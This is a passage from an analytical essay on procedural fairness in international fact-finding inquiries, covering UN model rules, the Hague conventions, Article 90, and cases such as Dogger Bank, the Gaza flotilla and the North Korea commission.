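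The guidelines create no general right of reply. Paragraph 61 applies only "where it is the practice for the NGO" to send its report to the government before publication. An NGO with that practice should include the government's comments if the government consents, and should record any failure to respond. An NGO without that practice can publish its report on Norland without warning and still comply with the guidelines.

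According to the preamble, readers can nevertheless reasonably rely on a report's allegations and conclusions if it follows the guidelines. That claim seems too strong for a disputed incident like the one at the market. Norland may have the logs that would settle the question, and the guidelines don't require the NGO to ask for them. The guidelines partly make up for this by calling for reports that describe their methods, name the delegates, disclose who paid for the mission and identify any third-party evidence that the delegation did not verify. These disclosures let a careful reader discount a weak report, though a journalist in a hurry might still rely on it.

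There is some evidence that people still use the Lund-London text. Demree (2021), in *Choice of Law in International Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions*, cites a 2015 edition that has non-governmental organisations in its title and defines fact-finding to include an "activity" as well as a mission or visit. The broader definition could cover research that investigators do from abroad. More recently, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, which is an NGO despite its name, introduced its *KHRC Guideline to Fact-Finding Missions* (2023) in almost the same words as the Lund-London preamble. The Open Society Justice Initiative (2015) consulted local groups about separate minimum standards for NGOs that deal with the International Criminal Court, which suggests that some practitioners wanted more specific rules for material that might reach a prosecutor.

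### The UN's 2015 guidance and model rules

By 2015 OHCHR had supported or sent out close to 50 inquiries, and it drew on that experience to write its handbook. In the foreword, then High Commissioner Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein says "a degree of flexibility" has helped commissions deal with very different situations. The first of the handbook's eleven principles is "do no harm", which means that investigators must not endanger the people they meet. The principles also include impartiality and objectivity, which require a commission to collect facts from all relevant sources, but none of the eleven gives the accused state a right to answer.

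At its first meeting, a commission should agree on its terms of reference, including the period, territory and parties it will examine and its standard of proof. It should also agree on its methods for gathering, checking and protecting information. OHCHR advises it to consider adopting rules of procedure, and offers 23 model rules. These are optional, and OHCHR accepts that short inquiries may need them less. Many cover internal matters such as electing a chair, choosing a working language and storing the archives.

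| | 1970 draft | 2015 model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 25 | 23 |
| Changes to the rules | The mandating body must authorise them | The commission adapts the rules itself |
| The state's representative | The state may appoint one | No provision |
| The state's evidence | The state may submit it | The commission may request and receive it |
| Questioning witnesses | The state may do so | The commission interviews witnesses; the state has no right to question them |
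| Witnesses' oath | Yes | No provision |
| Investigators' promise | An oath | A written declaration |

The 2015 rules also contain no right to comment on a draft. Under Rule 20, the members draft the report in private and submit it to the mandating body. Rule 15 makes all information about the commission's work confidential and forbids sharing it with outsiders. Read literally, Rule 15 would prevent a commission from sending its draft to Norland.

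OHCHR is less strict elsewhere in the handbook. It reports that commissions have often given the accused state a copy of the report a few days before publication, so that the government could prepare for the debate. In a few cases, commissions sent an unedited report and asked for comments by a deadline. Some states received nothing in advance, especially if they had refused to cooperate or the commission was short of time. If a government has answered allegations in meetings or letters, the commission decides how to reflect the answers and usually works them into the relevant parts of the report.

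The model rules also have no procedure for recusal, the withdrawal of an investigator whose impartiality is in reasonable doubt. OHCHR relies instead on checks before the appointment. Candidates must disclose anything that could raise questions about them, such as publications on the subject of the inquiry, political affiliations or financial interests in the country. Rule 6 provides for a replacement only when a member resigns or can no longer serve. If Norland discovered an old article in which a commissioner had called its generals murderers, it could write to the commission or to the Human Rights Council, but nobody would have to rule on the complaint. The Lund-London Guidelines, which cover private organisations, are stricter on this point than the UN's model rules.

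Norland's lawyers could cite Rule 13, which requires the inquiry to conform to relevant international standards. OHCHR lists the General Assembly's 1991 declaration among those standards, so Norland could argue that it must be allowed to give its views at every stage. The argument is reasonable, but only the commission itself would hear it.

### Whether each inquiry should choose its own rules

Bassiouni, who had complained in 2001 that the UN had no standard procedure, later tried to supply one. *Siracusa Guidelines for International, Regional and National Fact-Finding Bodies* (Bassiouni and Abraham, 2013) addresses official inquiries of every kind, a different audience from that of the Lund-London text. More than 80 experts contributed, according to the publisher, Intersentia. The guidelines cover an inquiry's creation, investigation, report and follow-up. In an endorsement for the book,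 Karen Koning AbuZayd, a member of the UN's Syria commission, praised them as a framework for clarity and consistency.

Private experts cannot bind the UN, and when OHCHR published its own list of standards and manuals two years later, it included only UN texts, leaving out both the Siracusa and the Lund-London guidelines. HPCR, a research programme at Harvard, wrote a practitioner's handbook on commissions of inquiry. In recommendations on human rights investigations, ELAC (2017), an Oxford institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict, welcomed the "wealth of guidance" and listed these texts beside UN manuals on killings and torture.

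Critics of flexible inquiry could argue from the same list that an accused state cannot know beforehand how a commission will treat it, because the commission can pick from half a dozen guides and then adapt whichever it picks. One commission might send Norland a draft, while another, investigating the neighbour, sends nothing. Both may have good reasons, but Norland is unlikely to believe that. Critics could also cite Andenæs's warning that errors in one report can undermine trust in international monitoring generally, and that powerful states notice such errors and can use them at will.

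Defenders reply that commissions face situations too different for a single code. Some work in the country with the government's consent, while others must interview refugees across the border. Not all of them are created by the UN, either. Aksenova and Bergsmo mention a mission on the 2008 conflict in Georgia that the Council of the European Union set up, and no UN code would automatically have applied to it. A commission can still make its choices predictable by settling its rules in advance, as Bisset recommends, and publishing them. OHCHR recommends publication at the start of the work, but Rule 14 lets the commission decide whether to publish its terms of reference and methods, and that discretion considerably weakens the reply.

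Andenæs accepts that procedural demands could become heavy enough to paralyse an inquiry, so he proposes a few absolute standards and would make most other requirements proportionate to the circumstances. He doesn't specify which standards should be absolute, but the need to protect witnesses suggests one way to choose them. Investigators need discretion over where to hold an interview and how much of it to reveal, because both depend on who might get hurt. Publishing the standard of proof, or having somebody rule on a complaint of bias, puts no witness in danger, and a commission could do both whether or not the government cooperates.

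A chance to comment on the draft findings is harder to classify. It need not expose anyone if the commission removes identifying details, and a fixed deadline would stop Norland from using it to delay the report. But it also gives the government time to guess who the sources were and pressure them before the report comes out.

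## The case for procedures agreed with the accused state

A commission that lets the accused state comment on a draft can also shorten the deadline for comments or decide not to ask for them. Supporters of agreed procedures object to this imbalance of power and think a finding settles a dispute only if the accused state helped decide how investigators would reach it.

A non-binding report ends a dispute only if the government it criticises accepts it. Governments rarely accept criticism from investigators they did not help choose, and their own citizens rarely expect them to. If Norland had named one of the commissioners, put its own questions to the witnesses and promised in advance to respect the result, it would find it much harder to call the inquiry rigged. It would also be more likely to hand over its artillery logs, which nobody else has.

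The case for agreed procedures is mainly that they make findings more likely to be accepted, and only partly that they make them more accurate. If both governments accept a finding, it will end their dispute even if it is mistaken, but a correct finding may not end it if Norland rejects it. The argument is therefore strongest when the two states have to keep dealing with each other.

### The Hague rules

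The 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* left almost everything about inquiries to the disputing states. It had only six articles on the subject, as the University of Minnesota's text shows. The two states would sign a special agreement defining the facts in question, the commissioners' powers and the procedure. If they could not agree on the members, each would appoint two, and those four would choose a fifth. The convention's main procedural guarantee was a single sentence requiring the commission to hear both sides.

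A second conference in 1907 expanded the six articles to 28, which appear in the Centre for International Law's *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*. Most of the new rules were defaults that the two states could replace. Only one of a state's two appointees could now be its own national. If nobody could agree on the fifth member, the last resort was to draw lots.

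Each state could send an agent to represent it and hire lawyers to argue its case. The states would give each other their documents and lists of witnesses by fixed dates. Their representatives could attend every site inspection, although an inspection could go ahead without them if the commission had properly summoned them.

Witnesses testified one at a time in front of both states' agents and lawyers. The commission's president asked the questions, and the other members could add their own. The lawyers could not interrupt witnesses or question them directly, but they could ask the president to put further questions. Each witness then heard the record of their testimony, corrected it and signed it. The accused state had less control over questioning than under the UN's 1970 draft rules, but far more than under the 2015 model rules.

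The commission decided by majority, and a member's refusal to sign did not invalidate the report. The states had no right to see a draft, but they needed that right less than Norland would today, because they had already seen the evidence and could submit their own written summaries of the facts.

As in 1899, the report could state only facts. This makes a finding easier to accept, because a government can admit that its guns fired without admitting that it broke the law.

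The 1907 rules also relied heavily on goodwill. States promised to supply information only "as fully as they may think possible". Investigators needed permission to enter a state's territory and had to summon witnesses through the government of the place where they lived. A sailor testifying in support of his own government had little to fear from these rules, but a villager accusing the army that controlled her village would have had to do so in front of that army's lawyers.

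### Dogger Bank

The 1899 rules were first tested during Russia's war with Japan. On the night of 21 October 1904, a Russian fleet bound for the Far East fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea, killing two fishermen, wounding six and sinking a boat. France suggested an inquiry to keep the quarrel from getting worse, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*.

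Britain and Russia first had to agree on what the commission would investigate. *The Baltic Fleet* (1904), in New Zealand's Mataura Ensign, relayed reports of "serious hitches" over this, which the governments overcame by changing the text. The agreement they signed on 25 November, printed in the UK Government's *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904), asked the commission to decide who was responsible and how much blame they deserved. In the best-known success of the Hague system, the two governments therefore ignored one of its main restrictions, which limited commissions to establishing facts.

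Under the agreement, Britain, Russia, France and the United States each supplied one senior naval officer to the commission, and the fifth seat went to an Austrian admiral. All five members knew from experience what a lookout could see at night. Britain and Russia also each appointed an agent and a legal adviser. The commission met in Paris and settled the details of its own procedure. Russia could argue its case but could not block a finding, because the commission decided by majority.

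Joseph Choate, the American ambassador in London, forwarded a translation of the commission's report in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905). Russian agents had warned the fleet to expect attacks by torpedo boats. On the evening of the shooting, a damaged transport ship, the *Kamchatka*, fell behind, fired on a Swedish vessel and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it from all sides. Admiral Rojdestvensky, the fleet's commander, had reason to think such boats could reach him at about one in the morning.

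Around that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, a routine signal to the fishing boats. They then saw what they took for a torpedo boat, and the admiral ordered his ships to fire. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes and hit one of Russia's own cruisers. Another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers earlier, lit them with a searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

All five commissioners, including the Russian, agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. The majority concluded that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that the firing was not justifiable and that Rojdestvensky was responsible for it. The Russian commissioner disagreed, and the report recorded his conviction that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent. But all five agreed that the admiral had done everything he could to spare boats he recognised as trawlers. They ended by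 declaring that their findings cast no discredit on his military qualities or his humanity.

Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000 in damages, although the agreement had not mentioned compensation. But in London, the Daily Express called the report "political, not judicial", and the Chronicle said that England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions, according to a round-up in Papers Past's *The Russian Outrage*.

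The Express had a point, because it is hard to see how an admiral could shell fishing boats without justification and suffer no discredit. But the compromise probably helped end the dispute. Britain got a finding that its fishermen were innocent, and Russia could pay without disgracing its navy. Someone who cares most about an accurate record could fairly complain that Russia got a gentler report because it took part in the inquiry.

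It is also unclear how much the procedure contributed to Russia's decision to pay. Russia was already fighting Japan and would have struggled to fight Britain as well, so it might have paid anyway.

### The Red Crusader

More than half a century later, Britain and Denmark used a similar inquiry in another trawler dispute. In May 1961 a Danish fisheries inspection ship arrested the *Red Crusader*, a Scottish boat, near the Faroe Islands and put two men aboard. The skipper locked them up and tried to escape, and the Danish captain fired on the boat.

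In the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1961), the two governments named a Belgian, a Frenchman and a Dutchman as the three commissioners. A British minister told Parliament that the commission was delayed by the search for qualified people willing to serve (Hansard, 1961). Each government could question the other's witnesses directly, which the 1907 rules had not allowed. Both promised to accept the findings as final.

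The commission found partly for each side. It found that the trawler had spent 14 minutes inside the fishing limit without stowing its gear, but found no proof that it had fished there. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* reports that the commission also found that the trawler's escape did not justify such violent firing. Hansard's *Scottish Trawler Red Crusader Incident* records that the governments then dropped all claims against each other but kept their own views of the law. The trawler's owners gave up their claim for compensation.

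These two successes are among only five reports of this kind in WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry*. All five, from 1905 to 1962, concern ships. Incidents at sea suit the method well because they are usually brief and involve few people. More importantly, the list includes only governments that had agreed to an inquiry, and many of them probably wanted the quarrel to end. These cases can't show whether an agreed procedure would have persuaded a government that wanted to keep the facts hidden.

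### Article 90 and its little-used commission

The Geneva Conventions of 1949, the main treaties on the treatment of war victims, provide for an inquiry if one warring state accuses another of a violation. But the two states must agree on the procedure after the accusation, and no states have ever completed such an inquiry.

Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the conventions, was meant to avoid this problem. It created a standing body, now called the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. States accept the commission's authority by making a declaration, and those that have done so elect its 15 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Any of these states can ask for an inquiry into an alleged grave breach or other serious violation by another, without needing the accused state's permission. In all other cases, the accused state has to consent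 to the particular inquiry.

A chamber of seven investigates unless the parties agree otherwise. The commission's president consults both sides and appoints five commission members to the chamber, and each side then appoints one more person. Nobody in the chamber may be a national of either side, so a state could not appoint one of its own admirals, as Russia did for the Dogger Bank inquiry. If a state misses the deadline for its appointment, the president fills the seat. The Hague rules had no such remedy for a state that left its own seats empty.

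The chamber invites both sides to present evidence and can collect more itself, including on site. It must fully disclose all the evidence to both sides, which can comment on it and challenge it. Article 90 makes no exception for witnesses in danger, so on a literal reading Norland would receive the two villagers' statements with their names. The commission sends its findings of fact and any recommendations to the parties, and can publish its findings only if all of them ask it to.

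More than 70 states have accepted the commission's authority. It was created in 1991 but did not carry out its first investigation until 2017. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which both Russia and Ukraine belong, had asked it to examine an explosion that killed a paramedic on an OSCE patrol in eastern Ukraine. Even then, the commission worked under a special agreement with the OSCE rather than on a complaint by a state.

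States have probably made so little use of the commission for several reasons. A complaint can go ahead automatically only if both sides have made the declaration, and many of the states most often at war have not. Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, and Russia withdrew its declaration in 2019. Most recent wars have been civil wars, which generally fall outside the protocol, so the commission needs the consent of everyone involved. Victims and charities can't start an inquiry. In 2015 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières wanted the commission to investigate an American air strike on its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The commission offered its services, but the American and Afghan governments did not consent.

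An accusing state also has little to gain from an agreed procedure. It must open its own evidence to challenge and may face a complaint in return, and the accused state can keep the findings secret. A resolution in the Human Rights Council is quicker and embarrasses the accused state more.

### Two inquiries into the Gaza flotilla

In 2010 UN bodies set up two inquiries into the same event, and Israel, the accused state, took part in only one. On 31 May Israeli forces boarded six ships that were trying to break Israel's naval blockade of Gaza. They killed nine passengers on the largest, the *Mavi Marmara*. The Human Rights Council sent a fact-finding mission, and the Secretary-General created a panel led by Geoffrey Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand.

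| | Human Rights Council mission | Palmer panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Investigate violations "resulting from the Israeli attacks" | Review the two national investigations, identify the facts and recommend ways to avoid a repetition |
| Members | Karl Hudson-Phillips, a former International Criminal Court judge; Desmond de Silva, a former war crimes prosecutor; Mary Shanthi Dairiam, a women's rights expert | Palmer; Alvaro Uribe, a former president of Colombia; Joseph Ciechanover of Israel; Özdem Sanberk of Turkey |
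| Access to Israel | Israel refused to cooperate | Israel supplied a national report and answered questions |
| Access to Turkey | Turkey assisted with visits and information | Turkey supplied national reports and answered questions |
| Witnesses | 112 interviews | None heard; the panel read written statements |
| Blockade | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Use of force | Disproportionate and unnecessarily violent | Excessive and unreasonable, although soldiers had to defend themselves |

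The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the international fact-finding mission to investigate violations of international law* (2010) explains that the mission's mandate appeared to assume that Israel had committed violations, so the members rewrote their terms of reference to ask whether there had been any. Israel still called the mission unnecessary, since an Israeli commission and the Secretary-General's panel were already at work, and later asked the mission to wait for them. The mission replied that only the Council could grant a delay.

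The Palmer panel had help from Israel and Turkey but could approach people only through officials the two governments had designated. For this reason, Palmer, Uribe and colleagues (2011) accepted in *Report of the Secretary-General's Panel of Inquiry* that they could not make definitive findings of fact or law. The four members were supposed to agree on the report. When they could not, Palmer and Uribe adopted it under a rule that let the two of them decide, and the Israeli and Turkish members added separate statements.

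The two inquiries were closer on the killings than on the blockade. The mission found clear evidence to support prosecutions for wilful killing and torture or inhuman treatment. The panel found that passengers had put up organised and violent resistance, but also that Israel had given no satisfactory explanation for any of the nine deaths. Most of the dead had several gunshot wounds, including some in the back or from close range. Israel would have found the panel's criticism harder to dismiss than the mission's, because it had taken part in the panel and had a chance to explain the wounds.

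On the blockade, Palmer and colleagues pointed out that the mission had received no information from Israel and could not consider the Israeli commission's report. This is the comparison's best evidence for agreed procedures. But the two inquiries also analysed the blockade differently. The mission considered it together with Israel's restrictions on goods entering Gaza by land, and concluded that the blockade disproportionately harmed civilians and collectively punished them. The panel assessed the naval blockade separately, and thought that closing the sea had added little to the shortages because Gaza had no port for large cargo ships. Israel's cooperation would not necessarily have changed the mission's view of which restrictions to count.

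The comparison cannot isolate the effect of Israel's participation, because the two inquiries differed in many other ways, any of which could have affected the findings. The mission looked for violations, interviewed survivors, and published its report less than two months after it started work. The panel took about a year, dealt with officials, and could read an Israeli report that had not existed when the mission finished. It was also supposed to help repair relations between Israel and Turkey, which gave it a reason to offer each government something.

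The panel's report, published in September 2011, did not settle the dispute either. Turkey expelled the Israeli ambassador, as Global Issues reported in *Flotilla Report Leaks, Turkey Expels Israeli Ambassador* (2011). It also suspended military cooperation and announced plans to go to the International Court of Justice, according to Jadaliyya. The panel had recommended a statement of regret and a payment to the victims. Israel apologised in 2013 and agreed in 2016 to pay $20 million, but by then both governments had other reasons to repair relations. The panel's experience suggests that a government may reject an inquiry's result even if it took part and had one of its own people on the panel.

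### Whether consent gives the accused state a veto

Israel cited the panel as a reason not to cooperate with the Council's mission. An accused state can avoid one inquiry by cooperating with another that it prefers. The mission observed that the public has less confidence in an investigation when its subject plays a pivotal role in it.

The danger is greater if nobody can investigate without the accused state's consent. Norland would probably agree to an inquiry if it were innocent or expected a mild report, and refuse if it had shelled the market. Guilty states would then escape investigation more often than innocent ones. The General Assembly's 1991 declaration, quoted in the United Nations training manual, generally requires a state's consent before a mission enters its territory, so some need for consent is unavoidable. But a commission can still work from outside the country.

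Supporters of agreed procedures can reply that a state may help shape an inquiry without being able to stop it. The ILO's commission on Portugal, for example, consulted both governments without needing their approval. A state that has accepted the authority of the Article 90 commission cannot block an inquiry by refusing to appoint its member of the chamber. States can also agree to a procedure by treaty before any accusation, when none of them knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. Agreeing in advance seems the best answer to the objection, although it does not cover governments that never sign or that later withdraw, as Russia did from Article 90.

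It also helps to have a fallback inquiry that needs nobody's consent. The Secretary-General announced his panel two months after the Council had ordered its own mission, and Israel may have been more willing to take part in the panel because it distrusted the mission. If Norland knew that investigators would go ahead without it, it would have a reason to bargain over the choice of members and the questioning of witnesses. The investigators could give way on some points, but not on Norland's access to witnesses it might harm.

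None of this helps much when a government is accused of abusing its own people. Britain could demand an inquiry on behalf of its fishermen and appoint a commissioner to hear their case. A prisoner whom Norland has tortured usually has no government to do this for him, and a procedure that Norland has negotiated with other states may leave him out.

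## Whether the accused state should see the evidence and answer before publication

If a commission claims to have given Norland a right of reply, it may have sent Norland a letter at the start, a list of questions halfway through or a draft to correct, or it may have printed Norland's objections at the back of the report. These steps prevent different mistakes, and some are much more burdensome than others.

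### Four kinds of reply

Notice of the allegations helps Norland find evidence while it still exists. If the first letter names the market and the date, Norland can save the artillery unit's logs and question the officers before they forget or retire. Giving notice takes the commission very little effort, but a guilty government could use the warning to destroy the logs or look for whoever complained. The commission can reduce the danger to the person who complained by describing the event without explaining how it heard about it.

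Questions during the inquiry are useful when the government knows something that would change the direction of the work. If Norland replies that a different unit held the ridge that day, the investigators can look for witnesses who saw that unit. A mistake is probably easiest to correct at this stage, because nobody has yet based a conclusion on it. But Norland can tell from the questions what interests the investigators, and it can't rebut a conclusion that they haven't reached yet.

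Only a draft lets the state see how the commission has put the evidence together. Norland might notice a mistranslated order, a wrong map reference or an inference that ignores part of its earlier reply. Inviting a reply to a draft is also the most burdensome option, because it takes several weeks at the end of the inquiry, when the commission has the least time, and somebody has to check the government's answer. The government may also leak the draft, lobby to soften it or use it to work out who the sources were.

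Printing the accused state's response with the report stops the commission from misrepresenting the state's position and lets readers compare the two accounts, though it doesn't correct errors in the report. The UN commission on Libya, which examined NATO's bombing as well as the conduct of Libyan forces, attached its correspondence from NATO as an annex. Printing a response takes little effort, but the commission must be free to remove a witness's name from it.

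Few UN commissions have sent the accused state a draft for comment. Commissions often send an advance copy a few days before release instead, which gives the government time to write a press statement but hardly any time to correct an error.

A state's published reply may also go untranslated. Most UN reports have a limit of 10,700 words, so commissions put longer material in annexes, and OHCHR notes that the UN usually translates only the main report. Someone who reads the report in Arabic or Chinese may therefore see the full accusation but only a summary of the government's answer.

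### Showing part of the evidence

Norland can answer an allegation properly only if it knows roughly what evidence supports the allegation. If disclosing all the evidence would endanger someone, the commission can disclose part of it.

A summary might tell Norland that two residents saw flashes from the ridge shortly before the explosions. Norland could show that the ridge was empty, but without the residents' names it couldn't show that one of them was abroad that week. It would also have to trust the commission to summarise the statements fairly, including any parts that help Norland's case.

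Redaction means giving Norland the original document with the dangerous parts blacked out. It preserves the witness's own words, so Norland can see whether she said "I saw" or "people told me". OHCHR tells commissions that they may have to redact material even if the source has agreed to share it. They should keep the redacted copy with the original and make the same cuts in every translation. They should also reassess the danger whenever someone asks for the material, because a witness who was safe during the inquiry may be at risk a year later.

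A third option is a cleared representative, a lawyer who sees the whole file on Norland's behalf but may not pass on its secrets. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in national security cases. After reading the secret material, they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the person must still know enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. The court did not accept general assertions as enough if the decisive evidence was secret.

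That ruling concerned people in detention, but a state that received only a vague allegation couldn't properly instruct its representative either. A government might also distrust a lawyer who couldn't report back to it, though a commission could let Norland choose from a list of lawyers with no ties to either side.

All three methods make it harder for the state to test a source. Norland may know that the witness has a grudge against the unit's commander or is related to a rebel leader. Investigators can ask her about such things, but may not know what to ask. So it seems reasonable for a commission to avoid basing a serious finding only on testimony the state had no chance to test, and to tell readers when it has had to do so.

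### The North Korea commission

The UN's inquiry into North Korea in 2013 and 2014 gave the accused government more chances to answer than most inquiries do. The Human Rights Council created it in March 2013, the first time it had set up such a body without a vote, and Michael Kirby, a former judge of Australia's highest court, chaired it. North Korea announced at once that it would "totally reject and disregard" the resolution. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the detailed findings of the commission of inquiry* (2014) lists most of the commission's attempts to change the government's mind.

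| Date | The commission's approach | North Korea's response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2013 | Letter to its Geneva mission requesting a meeting | Acknowledged receipt, rejected the mandate |
| 5 July 2013 | Letter requesting cooperation and access | Acknowledged receipt, rejected the mandate |
| 16 July 2013 | Letter to Kim Jong-un, the country's leader, requesting access | None |
| From August 2013 | Invitations to examine the evidence and speak at public hearings | None |
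| 17 September 2013 | Offer of dialogue at the Human Rights Council | Rejected the commission's update |
| 29 October 2013 | Offer of dialogue at the General Assembly, without preconditions | Did not take it up |
| 7 January 2014 | Written assurances and an offer to discuss progress on the report | None |
| Before publication | Full findings, with a request for comments and factual corrections | Continued to reject the inquiry |

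The commission's invitation to North Korea to join the hearings included some features of a trial. Kirby (2014) explains in *Will Human Rights in North Korea Change?* that North Korea could have sent a representative and made written and oral submissions. With the commission's permission, it could also have questioned witnesses and called its own. Because the first hearings were in Seoul, South Korea, the commission offered to seek diplomatic immunity for the representative.

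More than 80 witnesses and experts testified publicly to the UN commission of inquiry on North Korea in Seoul, Tokyo, London and Washington, and the commission put recordings and transcripts online. North Korean officials could therefore examine this evidence even if they did not attend the hearings. But the commission heard most witnesses in confidential interviews, more than 240 in total, because many feared for relatives at home. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the commission of inquiry on human rights* (2014) records that most potential witnesses living abroad were afraid to testify even in confidence.

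North Korea replied only in general terms. Its state news agency called the testimony slander by "human scum", and its delegate told the Council that hostile forces had fabricated the commission's update, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council holds interactive dialogue* (2013). At the same session, Kirby invited the government to produce evidence that any of the testimony was untrue (*Oral Update by Mr. Michael Kirby*, 2013).

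On 20 January 2014 Kirby wrote to Kim with a summary of the findings. He warned that the commission would recommend referring the situation to the International Criminal Court to try all those responsible, "including possibly yourself", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *N. Korea's Kim faces trial chance, UN says* (2014). He also explained that commanders can be responsible for crimes in which they took no direct part. UN reports rarely implicate a country's leader directly, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Kim therefore had personal notice of a possible criminal case, in addition to the chance his government had to comment.

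The commission published its report on 17 February. It found that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, including in political prison camps and through deliberate starvation and the abduction of foreigners. It attached its correspondence with Kim and with China, which it asked to stop sending North Korean refugees back. China had refused the commission's request to visit its border region.

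The chance to comment on the findings was probably less valuable than it looks. The detailed findings run to more than 1,200 paragraphs. Kirby says the commission effectively had to finish its report by the first week of January to allow for translation, and the published version is dated 7 February. If the government received the findings around the time of Kirby's letter to Kim, it had less than three weeks before the report's published date. It could have corrected a place name or a date in that time, but would have struggled to change a main conclusion. It had a much better opportunity at the hearings, months earlier.

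North Korea's absence also left the commission, as Kirby acknowledges, with no opponent or lawyer to point out weaknesses in the testimony, so the members had to question doubtful witnesses themselves. They showed some restraint and did not find that North Korea had used chemical weapons or committed genocide, although some submissions had urged a genocide finding. They also noted that the share of religious believers had fallen from about 23 per cent to under 1 per cent, but did not consider it proven that the state had exterminated believers.

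In January 2015 one of the best-known witnesses, Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that parts of his story were wrong. He had described growing up in a prison camp and watching the execution of his mother and brother. He now said that some of these events had happened in a different camp, and that guards had tortured him when he was 20, not 13. In *Identical letters dated 21 January 2015 from the Permanent Representative* (2015), the UN ambassador of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea claimed that Shin's testimony had "mainly contributed" to the report.

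The ambassador was exaggerating, since hundreds of people had given evidence and satellite images showed large facilities that matched witnesses' descriptions of the camps. But Kirby had argued that sceptics could watch the testimony online and judge it for themselves, and Shin's mistakes went uncorrected for 17 months after he testified. Watching a witness is evidently a poor way to detect changed details such as the name of a camp or his age.

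The government was better placed to discover this. In October 2014 it released a video in which Shin's father denied that the family had ever lived in a political prison camp. If it had raised specific objections in 2013, the commission could have questioned Shin again before publication. But the father was living under the control of the government he was defending, so nobody outside the country could tell whether he spoke freely. The disclosure that helped the government challenge Shin also showed it which relatives to approach.

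The UN Human Rights Council (2014) praised the commission for keeping North Korea's government informed and inviting it to the hearings. After publication, North Korea invited the High Commissioner for Human Rights to visit for the first time, resumed talks with the European Union and released three American prisoners. A later UN Human Rights Council document attributes this mostly to the findings and an approaching debate in the General Assembly. But North Korea still stayed away from a Security Council meeting on the report that December, as CSIS's *Tenth Anniversary of UN Commission of Inquiry Report on Human Rights Abuses* notes, and refused to meet a group of UN experts who followed up the inquiry, according to the UN Human Rights Council. Publicity seems to have influenced the government more than any invitation to correct the record.

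### When the accused state will not answer

Kirby argues that in most legal systems, a decision-maker can rely more readily on testimony that the other side could have answered but didn't. A criminal defendant may stay silent and leave the prosecution to prove its case, but Kirby says this exception did not apply because the commission was not holding a trial. This reasoning is fair to North Korea as a state, but less fair to an official such as Kim if a prosecutor later treats the government's silence as evidence against him.

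Relying more readily on unanswered testimony is also different from drawing an adverse inference. If Norland says nothing about the two villagers' accounts, the commission may have more confidence in them. It draws an adverse inference if it asks for the artillery logs, Norland refuses, and it concludes from the refusal that the logs would have placed the guns on the ridge, which no witness has said.

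The International Court of Justice was cautious about drawing conclusions from withheld evidence in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships. When Britain refused to produce its naval orders, citing secrecy, the court would not draw any conclusion from the refusal that differed from what had happened at sea. But it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because Britain could not easily collect evidence in waters that Albania controlled.

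The commission could fairly draw an adverse inference from Norland's refusal to share its logs if it had asked for those particular logs, Norland probably had them, and Norland gave no good reason for refusing. The commission should also have considered safer ways to share them, such as letting one neutral officer read the entries for 3 May. Even then, the refusal should only strengthen a case that other evidence already supports, because Norland might be protecting a different secret, such as the position of an air defence battery. A general refusal to deal with the commission justifies an even weaker inference, because a government with nothing to hide about the market may still object to the mandate.

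A state that ignored a genuine invitation to respond can't reasonably complain that it had no hearing. To be genuine, the invitation must describe the allegations, allow enough time to answer them and reach the state while the investigators can still change their minds. North Korea received such an invitation before the UN commission of inquiry held its hearings. China's ambassador nevertheless suggested that the report was flawed because the commission had not gained access to the country. Michael Kirby, the commission's chair, replied that accepting this argument would give every accused government a veto, which the UN Charter does not provide.

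But the state can still raise other objections, such as that the mandate was biased or the evidence too weak, and investigators still have to prove their findings. Similarly, if one side fails to appear before the International Court of Justice, the court's statute requires it to satisfy itself that the other side's claim is well founded in fact and law.

The investigators therefore have to look for the best answer the absent government could have given. They can search its public statements and court filings, and look for independent evidence that helps its case. They could also assign a staff member to argue against the draft. Bergsmo and Stahn recommend that managers reward colleagues who question their organisation's fact-finding. The staff member would not know what was in Norland's logs but might notice that nobody had asked for them.

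### Goldstone's reconsideration

Israel refused to cooperate with the UN's 2009 mission on the Gaza conflict because it considered the mandate one-sided. The mission sent written questions to Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the authorities in Gaza before it finished its analysis, and only Israel did not reply. The report found that both sides had committed war crimes, and that Israeli forces had deliberately attacked civilians in several incidents.

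In April 2011 Richard Goldstone, the South African judge who had led the mission, wrote in the Washington Post that the report would have been different if he had known in 2009 what he had since learned. He explained that the mission had concluded that Israeli attacks on civilians were intentional in cases where it had no evidence for any other reasonable conclusion. Israel's military had since investigated many of the incidents, and Goldstone thought the results indicated that Israel had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy.

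His main example was an attack that killed about 29 members of the Samouni family. According to the Israeli investigation, a commander had apparently misread a drone image. Goldstone regretted that Israel had not given the mission such evidence, because it would probably have affected the findings on intent. Some commentators treated his article as a retraction of the whole report, but he told the Associated Press a few days later that he saw no reason at that point to reconsider anything else.

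The mission's other three members disagreed with him in the Guardian that month. They wrote that nothing of substance had appeared that would change the report's findings or conclusions. A UN follow-up committee had found that many Israeli investigations were unfinished, and it saw no sign that Israel was investigating those who planned and ordered the operation.

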